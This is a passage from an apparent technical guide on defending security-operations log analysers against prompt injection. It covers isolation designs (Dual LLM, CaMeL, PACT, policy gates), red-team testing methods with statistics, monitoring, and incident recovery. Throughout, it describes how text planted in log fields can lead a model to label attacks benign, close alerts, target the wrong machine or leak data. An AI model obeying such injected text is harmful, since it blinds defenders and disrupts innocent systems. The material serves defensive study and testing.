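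A parser can protect the facts in a report by copying the time, source address and status code directly from the log record, leaving the model to write only the commentary. The fields should be typed, with the address field accepting only a valid network address and the status field only a three-digit number, so that an attacker can't insert a sentence into either.

### Separating the reader from the tools

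*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes requests between them.

Suppose an analyst asks for a ticket summarising the day's web server alerts. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the records, which the controller stores as RECORDS. The privileged model then requests a summary of RECORDS. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as SUMMARY. Finally, the privileged model requests a ticket containing SUMMARY, and the controller inserts the text. The privileged model, which can call tools, has seen only the two names, so text an outsider has planted in the records can't make it call a different tool.

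Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model.

He also calls his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model can still write a misleading summary.

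#### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another flaw, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The quarantined model often supplies a value that a tool will use. If an analyst asks the system to isolate the machine named in an alert, the quarantined model reads the alert and returns a name. Injected text can make it return the payroll server's name instead. The privileged model, which never sees the name, then follows the correct plan but isolates the wrong machine.

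Their system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write a short program before anything reads the untrusted data. For this request, the program might look like this:

```
alert   = get_alert(4471)
machine = ask_reader("Which machine is affected?", alert)
isolate(machine)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Here `machine` comes from `alert`, which contains an outsider's text. Before the last line runs, a policy for the `isolate` tool checks this history and can block the call or ask a person. The policy could allow the call if the program had taken the name from a field that the logging system sets.

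This arrangement could also let a SOC use a cloud model without sending the provider its logs. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the organisation's own machines could read the logs while a stronger cloud model writes the program.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it makes agents less useful. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents. They also point out that every tool needs its own policy, which becomes hard to manage across hundreds of tools. Another problem they raise is that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer. An instruction hidden in a document could therefore end up in a summary, and a person reading the summary might follow it.

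A plan written in advance works for a daily report, where the steps are always the same. It works less well for an investigation, because investigators usually decide what to look up next from what they have just read, and a program written before anyone has read the logs can't anticipate everything in them.

### Six patterns applied to logs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to restrict an agent, including the dual-model pattern and the approach used in CaMeL, which they call code-then-execute. The table shows how each would apply to a log analyser.

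| Pattern | How a log analyser would use it | What injected text in a log can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a question into one of several prepared searches and never reads the results | Nothing through this model, but the analyst has to read the raw records |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any logs | Change the details of a planned call, such as a ticket's text |
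| Map-reduce | A separate model call labels each record, and code combines the labels | Change the label of its own record |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the logs for a model with tools | Change a summary or an extracted value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that processes the logs | Change whatever a reader model produces inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the analyst's request once the model has turned it into a search | Influence the answer through the retrieved records |

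Context minimisation helps if an analyst pastes an attacker's command into a request, but does little about logs that arrive through retrieval.

Map-reduce suits triage well. Because each record gets its own model call, text injected into one record can't change another record's label, and an attacker can't assemble an instruction from fragments in several records. Code can then group the labels by source address and time, which recovers some of the connections between events. However, injected text can still change the label of its own record, which is all an attacker needs if that record logs the request that carries out the attack.

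Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining design patterns because no single one is likely to be enough. For example, a log analyser could use map-reduce to assign labels and a separate component to take actions.

### Checking where each argument came from

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, check each argument (a detail the model supplies to a tool) instead of blocking every tool call influenced by untrusted text. Blocking every call influenced by a log would make an agent nearly useless, since even a ticket about an attack has to describe the log. Under their approach, a web page may determine the text of an email but not its recipient. Likewise, log text may appear in the body of a ticket but shouldn't decide which machine to isolate.

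Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. It then applies two rules:

```
trust(combined value) = lowest trust among its sources
allow an argument only if trust(value) ≥ minimum for its role
```

Under the first rule, untrusted text doesn't become more trustworthy by passing through a model. *PROVISO* (2026) similarly treats anything an agent produces after reading external content, including its reasoning, as external. When Fan and colleagues stopped PACT from tracking sources across several steps, its security score in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%.

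With correct labels, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. When software assigned the labels automatically for 20 real tools, it identified the role correctly 87.1% of the time and the provenance 77.4%. A SOC may be able to do better, because its parser already identifies the field each value came from and its agent may need only a few tools. But people still have to write the rules for those tools, and *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantees of systems like this depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

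Fan and colleagues also compared PACT with CaMeL on AgentDojo. On the three models they describe as strongest, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks, CaMeL about 30%, and an undefended agent 46.4% to 59.8%. The CaMeL figure comes from a competitor and is far below the 67% that Tallam and Miller cite, so how much CaMeL reduces task completion evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

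Both defences scored 100% for security on those models, but the undefended agents had already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks, so the defences only had to stop one to three more.

Nguyen's defence against actuator hijacking applies the same idea to a firewall.

#### A genuine address can be the wrong target

Provenance shows who wrote a field, but not whether it is wise to act on it. Even if the web server correctly records that the directory traversal request came from 198.51.100.7, hundreds of customers on a mobile network or in a large office may share that address. Blocking it would disconnect all of them, and the attacker can continue from another address.

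An attacker could also use this deliberately, by sending suspicious requests from a business partner's guest network so that the agent blocks the partner. The attack requires no injected text, and every field in the record would be true. Fan and colleagues exclude from PACT's guarantee a related case in which a model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values.

Before blocking an address, code should check the likely consequences. It can compare the address with lists of the organisation's and its partners' networks, and count the customers who have recently logged in from it. These checks need good records and can't identify every shared address. The code can also set the block to expire.

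### Policy gates

A policy gate is ordinary code that checks a proposed action against trusted records before the action runs. Addington built one called Agent-Lock for SOC agents. It looks up the target in the organisation's asset register and always blocks disruptive actions against the most critical machines, such as those that handle logins. It treats any machine missing from the register as critical. Another rule sends the decision to a person if the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds.

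Addington tested the gate on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. In the cases with injected text or forged logs, the gate reduced the rate of harmful or incorrect actions from 22% to zero. A strict output format alone reduced it only to 18%. With the gate, the agent's success against real threats fell from 98% to 94%, and the checks took 54 milliseconds on average. The experiment tested the checks on individual planned actions but not the rules about sequences of actions.

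Protecting critical machines this way has a drawback that these figures don't measure. If an intruder takes over a login server, the agent can't disconnect it, so the intruder keeps access until a person disconnects the server.

#### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of a policy gate with other defences. It has 130 scenarios in which an agent helps run a network. Each scenario contains an operator's task and a document such as a ticket, log excerpt or chat message. Forty documents are harmless, 40 contain blunt orders to ignore policy, and 40 contain more plausible text, such as a false approval or emergency. In the last 10, the organisation really has approved a configuration change and the agent should make it.

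The agent chose one of six simulated tools for reading telemetry, logs, instructions or the network's layout, opening a ticket, or changing a configuration. An action counted as unsafe if it changed a configuration without approval or, in some scenarios, revealed the layout. Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each faced all 80 attacks, for 240 trials per defence.

The researchers compared seven settings:

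- With no defence, the software ran whatever the model chose.
- A safety prompt warned that documents were untrusted and that risky changes needed approval.
- Self-Reminder repeated the warning after the document.
- Spotlighting put delimiters around the document.
- A judge, which was a second call to the same model, reviewed the proposed action without seeing the document.
- A static block never allowed the configuration-change tool to run.
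- The policy gate allowed a change only if the approval record showed an approved status, an open maintenance window, a request number, and the correct tool, device and patch.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, blunt attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety prompt | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% | 30 of 30 |
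| Self-Reminder | 10.83% | 32.5% | 21.67% | Not tested |
| Spotlighting | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% | Not tested |
| Judge | 5% | 15% | 10% | Not tested |
| Static block | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The static block stopped all but 5% of the attacks, but it also stopped every legitimate change. In the 12 trials where the attack succeeded, the agent revealed the network's layout using a tool that the block didn't cover. A team that restricts only the tools that make changes can therefore still expose sensitive information.

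The judge had no access to the approval details, so it might also have rejected legitimate changes, but the researchers didn't test this. The Spotlighting result covers only delimiters, so it provides little evidence about the stronger forms of marking.

Defences that relied on the model following instructions also worked much better on some models than on others. With Spotlighting, Qwen2.5-7B took an unsafe action in 48.75% of attacks and Llama3.1-8B in 1.25%. With the gate, the rate was zero for all three models tested.

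The gate allowed unsafe actions in 0 of 240 attacks, but none of the attacks came with a matching approval record, so a correctly written gate could not have allowed the unauthorised changes. The researchers calculate a 95% upper limit of 1.58% for the true rate of unsafe actions, but the result is better evidence that the code works than of how often real attacks would succeed. In a separate check of the code, the gate allowed 10 valid changes and blocked 90 attempts in which one or two details of the approval were wrong.

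The models were still fooled with the gate in place. It blocked 82.5% of their proposed actions, the same share that had been unsafe without a defence, and replaced them with safe actions such as fetching logs. The researchers counted most of these replacements as useful, so the gate's 99.17% usefulness score on attacks shows that the system acted sensibly, although the model had often misjudged the situation.

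Shayoni and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the approval records. If someone forges an approval, or leaves an old one active, the gate may allow a harmful change. They also tested only a single step, in which the agent reads one document and chooses one tool. A real agent would keep going, and the logs it fetched as a safe alternative might contain more injected text.

### Least privilege and outgoing connections

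Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. If a log analyser never has to change the firewall, removing the tool that lets it do so is simpler than building a check on the tool's use.

A tool can also do more than its name suggests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of `find`, a standard command that locates files but can also run programs on them. They recommend replacing it with a purpose-built search tool that can't run programs. Similarly, a SOC could use a firewall tool that can add temporary blocks but can't delete rules, and a SIEM account that can read only one customer's logs.

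An agent that acts for an analyst should have no more access than that analyst has. Otherwise, the analyst could use the agent to read restricted records, and an attacker could do the same through injected text. With tight permissions, an investigation will sometimes stop because the agent can't read a record it needs, and a person then has to take over.

Limiting outgoing connections and showing links as plain text, as Google chose to do, blocks most of the leaks described earlier. Network controls outside the model should enforce the connection limits so that the model can't change them. Tallam and Miller warn that data can still leak through permitted channels, since an agent allowed to send email can put private data in an email.

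The number of requests an agent sends can reveal information even if their content doesn't. For example, if an agent contacted an approved website once for every failed login, the site's owner could count the failures. A SOC would rarely need to worry about this before blocking the more obvious ways to leak data.

### Human approval

Human approval is useful for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, because a person may know something that no record contains, such as that a supposedly minor server is running this month's payroll. However, how well it works depends heavily on what the approver sees.

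A user can approve one action while the system carries out another. In a slide from *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), the user approves a friend request and the system transfers money. In a SOC, the approval prompt might describe blocking a hostile scanner while the actual command would block the organisation's gateway.

Approval can fail even if the question put to the approver matches the command that will run. An approver who sees only the model's summary, with no independent evidence, adds little protection because the injected text may already have distorted that summary. If the summary falsely lists a payroll computer as infected, for example, isolating that computer looks like the right decision.

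Code should build the approval screen from the exact command, the parsed log fields, and the target's entry in the asset register. The model's explanation can appear below these, labelled as the model's. The approval should apply only to that command, so any later change to the target requires a new approval.

If an agent requests approval too often, Willison expects people to learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. Addington notes that an agent whose every decision needs review is merely a recommender. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Under their approach, an agent in a SOC might search logs freely, ask for a quick confirmation before making a minor internal change based on untrusted data, and need stronger approval before isolating a server. This reduces the number of requests, so people have more time to examine each one.

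### The example request in a complete design

Suppose the directory traversal request from 198.51.100.7 contains injected text claiming that the organisation's gateway sent it as part of an approved test. A system that combines these designs could handle the request as follows.

1. A detection rule matches the requested address and the status code of 200. It opens a high-severity alert that the model can't close.
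2. A parser copies the source address, time, status code and reply size into the report.
3. A model without tools reads the whole record. The injected text fools it, so it returns the label "benign" and a summary describing a routine test.
4. Code finds that the label conflicts with the alert and checks the calendar of scheduled tests. The calendar has no matching entry, so the alert goes to an analyst.
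5. A separate component receives the alert type and the parsed fields, but not the User-Agent or the summary. It proposes blocking 198.51.100.7 for an hour. It can't propose the gateway, because the gateway's address appears only in the injected text.
6. The policy gate checks whether the address belongs to the organisation or a partner and whether customers are using it. If so, the gate asks a person. Otherwise, it allows the temporary block.
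7. The analyst sees the alert, the original record and the calendar result first, followed by the model's summary in plain text.

The attacker failed to hide the alert or redirect the block, and the summary could not load an image that would leak data because it was shown as plain text. However, ordinary code provided most of this protection, and the model produced only a wrong label and a misleading paragraph. A SOC has little need for a language model to recognise a well-known attack.

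The model is more valuable for attacks that no rule covers, but this design gives less protection in those cases. If the rule in step 1 hadn't matched, no alert would have contradicted the "benign" label, and the attack might have gone unnoticed. The limits on tools and connections would still have applied.

Injected text can also influence the analyst in step 7 through the model's summary, which might describe a successful theft as a test or mention it only after several harmless details. An analyst with hundreds of other alerts may read the summary first and postpone the case. Code could instead fill in a summary template using only parsed fields, but this would omit the explanation that analysts want from a model.

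### Actions and judgements

A policy gate protects actions better than it protects judgements because code can compare an action with facts recorded elsewhere. For example, the gate can check the device and patch in a proposed configuration change against an approval record. Most verdicts have no similar record, so checking a verdict that a request was harmless would require the gate to have the correct answer already.

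A gate also checks only the actions a model proposes, so it offers no protection when injected text leads the model to conclude that nothing is wrong. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of unsafe actions doesn't cover misleading explanations, poor diagnoses or delayed escalations.

Developers can reduce the risk of injected text closing an alert by requiring separate evidence for the closure, such as an entry in the test calendar. If an alert lacks such evidence, the team must either leave it open for a person to review or accept that an outsider's wording may sometimes close such alerts.

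## Testing, monitoring and recovering a deployment

Published attack success rates come from other organisations' models, prompts and logs, so a security team has to test its own log analyser before relying on it. Some attacks will probably still succeed, and the team can repair the damage only if it has kept a record of what the model read and did.

### Preparing the test

A tester needs written permission from the system's owner and from any outside provider whose service the test will involve. Testing a copy of the deployment is safer than testing the live system. If the log analyser has tools, the test software should intercept and record each call without carrying it out, as Shah's did in *LogJack*. The tester should list any records added to a live SIEM so that the team can later remove them from retrieval. The records should not contain the word "test", because the model might treat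 it as an approval.

The tester should decide what counts as failure before the first run, since it is easy to excuse awkward results afterwards.

| Job | Failure on a malicious record | Failure on a harmless record |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The label is "benign", or there is no label and the software closes the case | The label is "malicious" |
| Summarising | The summary omits the attack, plays it down or changes a trusted fact | The summary reports an attack that didn't happen |
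| Recommending | The model advises doing nothing, or names the wrong target | The model advises blocking or isolating something |
| Acting | The agent closes the alert or acts against the wrong target | The agent takes any disruptive action |

Whatever job the model does, a link, image or web request that carries private data to an outsider also counts as a failure. A program can score labels and actions, and it can check that a summary contains certain facts, such as the requested file and the source address. A person should read a sample of the summaries to see how often the program scores them wrongly.

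### Building the cases

The deployment's own logs are the best starting material for testing. The tester can replay attacks the organisation has already seen and inject text into each attacker-controlled field, within the length that field accepts.

Each adversarial test case needs a clean control, which is the same log without the adversarial text. A third version, with harmless text of the same length in the same field, is also useful. If the harmless text changes the verdict too, the cause may be that the value is long and unusual, rather than its meaning.

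The test should include crude attempts to override the model's instructions, but most cases should use plausible wording, such as false approvals, forged conclusions and ordinary workplace excuses. These should follow the organisation's own habits, including its ticket number format. Some should make a false claim without giving any command.

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, describes an agent that the strongest existing attack hijacked in 11% of trials. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of trials. The model dates from October 2024, so neither figure describes current models, but the gap is a good reason to write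 new attacks whenever the model changes.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a three-stage testing routine. The tester first tries an existing attack. If that fails, the tester tries a set of reworded templates, and finally has a language model rewrite the text over ten rounds. A tester who sees every verdict has an advantage over most outsiders, so the test report should give results for fixed and adapted attacks separately.

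### Comparing each case with its clean control

Suppose a tester runs 100 malicious records with and without injected text and gets these results. The figures are invented.

| | Correct with injected text | Wrong with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean record | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong on the clean record | 2 | 4 |

The analyser missed 18 attacks when the records contained injected text and 6 when they did not. Of the 94 attacks it recognised in the clean records, it missed 14 (about 15%) when the text was added.

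Some of those 14 could be chance, because a model's answers vary and two verdicts changed in the opposite direction. McNemar's test, which Shayoni and colleagues used to compare defences, weighs the two kinds of change against each other:

```
(|14 − 2| − 1)² / (14 + 2) = 121 / 16 ≈ 7.6
```

If injected text had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

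Running each version five times is enough to reveal verdicts that vary. The tester should still count each case once in the table, for example by its most common verdict, because five runs of one record are not five different attacks. They should also report how many cases failed at least once.

### Measuring the whole pipeline

The tester should send the requests from outside, as an attacker would, and check for the injected text at every stage. An attack has to pass four of them:

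```
P(success) = P(the text survives ingestion)
           × P(retrieval selects it, if it survives)
           × P(the model obeys or believes it, if selected)
           × P(the result escapes later checks, if the model is misled)

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.04
```

In this invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 requests. The text survives in 800, and retrieval selects 400 of those. The text misleads the model in 80 of the 400, and 40 of the wrong results pass the later checks, so the attack success rate is 4% (40 of 1,000).

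A tester who pasted the same records straight into the prompt would find that the model fails 20% of the time. This figure and the 4% are both correct, and a team needs both. The 4% depends on retrieval missing half the records, so it would double if analysts narrowed their searches enough to retrieve every one. The provider might also replace the model, which would change the 20% even if the rest of the system stayed the same.

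### Several attempts

An outsider can usually send more than one request. Karanjai and colleagues still measured an 8.4% success rate with their defences in place. If an attacker had that chance on each of ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

```
1 − (1 − 0.084)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.916¹⁰ ≈ 0.58
```

or about 58%. Attempts may not be independent, however. Suppose 8.4% of wordings always work against a particular analyser and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one wording ten times then has only an 8.4% chance, while one who picks ten different wordings at random is back at about 58%.

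Published results show the same effect. The table compares measured success rates for three Claude models with the rates expected if each attempt were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 are from the system card that Schneier on Security quotes.

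| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The simple formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but much too pessimistic for 100 or more, probably because some tasks or attacks keep failing however often the attacker tries. It can also be too optimistic, since an attacker who learns from each failure may improve.

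CAISI found a similar pattern when it tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when any success in 25 attempts counted. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because sending a harmless email and running a malicious program are very different outcomes. A log analyser's test results should therefore give separate success rates for suppressed alerts, data leaks and harmful actions.

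### What zero failures can show

In the tests by Shayoni and colleagues, the policy gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack trials. The upper limit they give for the true rate, 1.58%, comes from a method called the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* trials. When the observed rate is zero, the upper limit is the value of *p* that is exactly 1.96 standard errors above zero:

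```
p = z × √(p(1 − p) / n)        with z = 1.96
p² = z² × p(1 − p) / n         squaring both sides
n × p = z² × (1 − p)           dividing by p and multiplying by n
p = z² / (n + z²)              solving for p

p = 3.84 / (240 + 3.84) ≈ 0.0158
```

By the same formula, a team that wants an upper limit below 1% needs 381 trials without a failure.

The 240 trials consist of 80 scenarios, each run once on each of three models. A team that uses only one of those models has 80 relevant trials, which gives an upper limit of 4.6%. The smaller sample matters less for a gate made of ordinary code than for a defence that relies on the model.

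The formula treats the attacks as a random sample, as does the calculation for Nguyen's eight scenarios, so its result doesn't apply to kinds of attack that nobody tested. In the Watchtower study, crude overrides changed none of 120 undefended labels, which gives an upper limit of 3.1% for that kind of attack, but false authority changed 68% of labels from the same model. A tester should calculate a separate limit for each kind of attack and name the kinds they didn't test.

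### Measuring lost usefulness

A defence that flags everything would pass most security tests, so the tester also has to measure how well the analyser does its ordinary work. The main figures are real attacks missed, false alarms, missing verdicts and cases passed to a person. If a defence sends 100 more cases a day for human review, and each takes five minutes, it adds more than eight hours of work a day.

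The harmless test cases must include work that the defence might obstruct. Shayoni and colleagues tested a static block on configuration changes, and 96.67% of the agent's actions on routine tasks were useful with or without it. Routine tasks alone would not have revealed the work that the block obstructed. A SOC that limits an agent's ability to isolate machines should therefore include test incidents in which isolation is the right response.

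### Mistakes that make a system look safe

An attack success rate of zero can mean that the system was broken. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tested attacks that make agents leak data through logging tools. GPT-5 scored 0% on two of the servers, but only because its tool calls were in the wrong format, and it couldn't complete the ordinary tasks either. The paper correctly attributes the zero to incompatible software, but a tester who looked only at the attack results could have mistaken it for resistance.

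| Mistake | Why the system looks safer than it is | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a simulated model | Pandey and Bhujang's simulation underestimated how well imitated structure would survive their defences | Test the model and version in use |
| Leaving out clean controls | A broken analyser can't follow injected text | Confirm that it handles the clean records correctly |
| Not checking retrieval | The model never receives the injected text, as in some of the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests | Search the finished prompt for the text |
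| Counting detection as resistance | A model that often flags injections can still run dangerous commands, as Sonnet 4.6 did in *LogJack* | Score warnings and actions separately |
| Using only old attacks | Developers may have trained the model on them | Add new wording written for this model |
| Searching summaries for "benign" | A summary can leave out the attack without using the word | Check for facts that must appear |

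Another mistake is to use the wrong figure from a developer's tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. Injection through logs is indirect, so the higher figure applies. It is still the rate at which attacks succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a SOC.

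### Keeping evidence during operation

For each analysis, the team should save the finished prompt, the identifiers of the retrieved records, the model's version and output, every tool call and the result of each later check. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without records of prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes, it can be hard to prove what data somebody accessed or how an attacker manipulated the system. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, also recommends recording changes to an agent's memory. *Input threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends recording the model version.

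The team must also keep this evidence long enough. In its slides, Amazon Web Services (2026) recommends checking that storage covers the average time it takes to detect an incident. That is a minimum, since many incidents take longer than average to detect. It also suggests simulating an incident and having analysts retrieve the evidence, which would reveal any gaps before a real attack.

Saved prompts contain the injected text and any passwords that were in the logs. Access to them should be at least as restricted as access to the logs, and no other model should read them without the same protections.

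In March, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for detecting what it calls prompt abuse. Its five steps are to find out which AI tools people use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate unusual output and keep reviewing the controls. In the worked example, an attacker targets an assistant that summarises web pages by placing text after the # sign in a web address. The steps also suit a log analyser, although this text would never appear in a web server's log because browsers don't send that part of the address to the server. Microsoft claims that with its monitoring and filters in place, "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries", but the experiments on filtering and marking don't support such a strong claim.

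### Signs of an attack

The simplest way to find suppression is to compare the model's verdicts with those of conventional rules, as in the complete design described earlier. The team can also watch for sudden changes in the share of alerts the model closes, or in the number of refusals and unfinished answers. A change may have an innocent cause, such as a new model version, but a new version is also a reason to repeat the tests.

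To find attacks that match no rule, a person can review a random sample of the cases that the model closed. If 1% of those cases were closed wrongly, a sample of 50 would contain at least one error about 39% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. Small samples can reveal a common failure but will probably miss a single well-disguised attack.

Text in a log field that reads like an instruction should raise an alert, even if the model ignored it. The search for full sentences suggested earlier for old logs can also run on new records as a detection rule, with a check for unusually long values. Some web crawlers describe themselves in the User-Agent field, which can trigger this rule, so the team will have to exclude the crawlers it knows.

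Such a rule can be useful even if it misses most attempts. If it has a 20% chance of detecting each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten, so repeated attempts also help the defender. The alert should go straight to a person, because a log analyser that triaged it would have to read the injected text again.

A team may have to write its own rule for a sentence in a username field. According to TechInformed, the playbook that Microsoft released in June includes rule templates for stolen credentials, jailbreak attempts, suspicious access and some agent activity, but these don't obviously cover that case.

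### Containing an incident

Incident-response guidance for AI is still developing. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security practitioners without deep knowledge of generative AI. The US standards agency NIST revised its general guide in 2025, and *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses possible additions for AI.

A team should decide before deployment how it will contain a compromised log analyser. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, explains in its slides that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks, so every system needs a plan for containing the incident in the meantime.

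Switching everything off is rarely the best plan. Amazon Web Services warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and Japan's AI Safety Institute wants organisations to be able to isolate the faulty part without shutting down the whole system. In an abstract for a NIST (2026) event, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containment has to limit what an agent may do, rather than which part of the network it occupies. For a log analyser, that could mean removing its tools and its permission to close alerts, while the SIEM keeps collecting logs and the conventional rules keep running.

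### Finding and repairing the damage

Suppose an analyst discovers on 26 October that the directory traversal request of 5 October contained injected text. The team should first preserve the original record, along with a digital fingerprint (a code that changes if anyone alters the record) and a list of everyone who handles it. It should then exclude the record from retrieval but keep it in the archive.

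The next task is to find every query for which the model read the record. Microsoft (2026) recommends in its June playbook that investigators first establish who used the AI system and when, then what it accessed, and only then interpret the warning signs. The team can search the saved prompts for the record's identifier. It should also search for the injected text, which may appear in other records or in tickets that a model wrote. If a later prompt included one of those tickets, the team has to trace that prompt's output too. TechInformed notes that some AI activity is hard to trace to a named user. A log analyser that runs under a shared account should therefore save the name of the analyst who asked each question.

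The search can leave many records to recheck because injected text in one record can change how the model interprets the records retrieved with it. If 12 queries each retrieved the poisoned record along with 19 others, up to 228 other records need rechecking. The team can start with those the model classified as harmless.

People should repeat these analyses without the model, using ordinary searches and detection rules. Running the same model again could reproduce the error, and removing the known injected text might leave other fragments. The saved prompts can still help explain why the model failed. Lambros calls the information needed to repeat a run a "reproducibility envelope" and argues that investigations fail if nobody captured it before the incident.

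If the log analyser is an agent, the team also has to use the saved tool calls to review everything it did from the first affected query onwards. A person should compare each action with trusted records before reversing it, because the agent may have blocked real attackers as well as innocent machines. A leak can't be undone, so the team has to replace any password or access token the model could have leaked.

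The injected text was probably meant to hide something, so the team still has to investigate the original attack. In this example, the visitor apparently obtained the server's account list three weeks earlier. Analysts should check for later logins to those accounts and examine other requests from 198.51.100.7, though the attacker may have changed address since.

Before restoring the log analyser's permissions, the team should add the incident to its test cases, along with a clean control and several rewordings of the adversarial prompt. A fix that stops only the original wording will fail on the rewordings.
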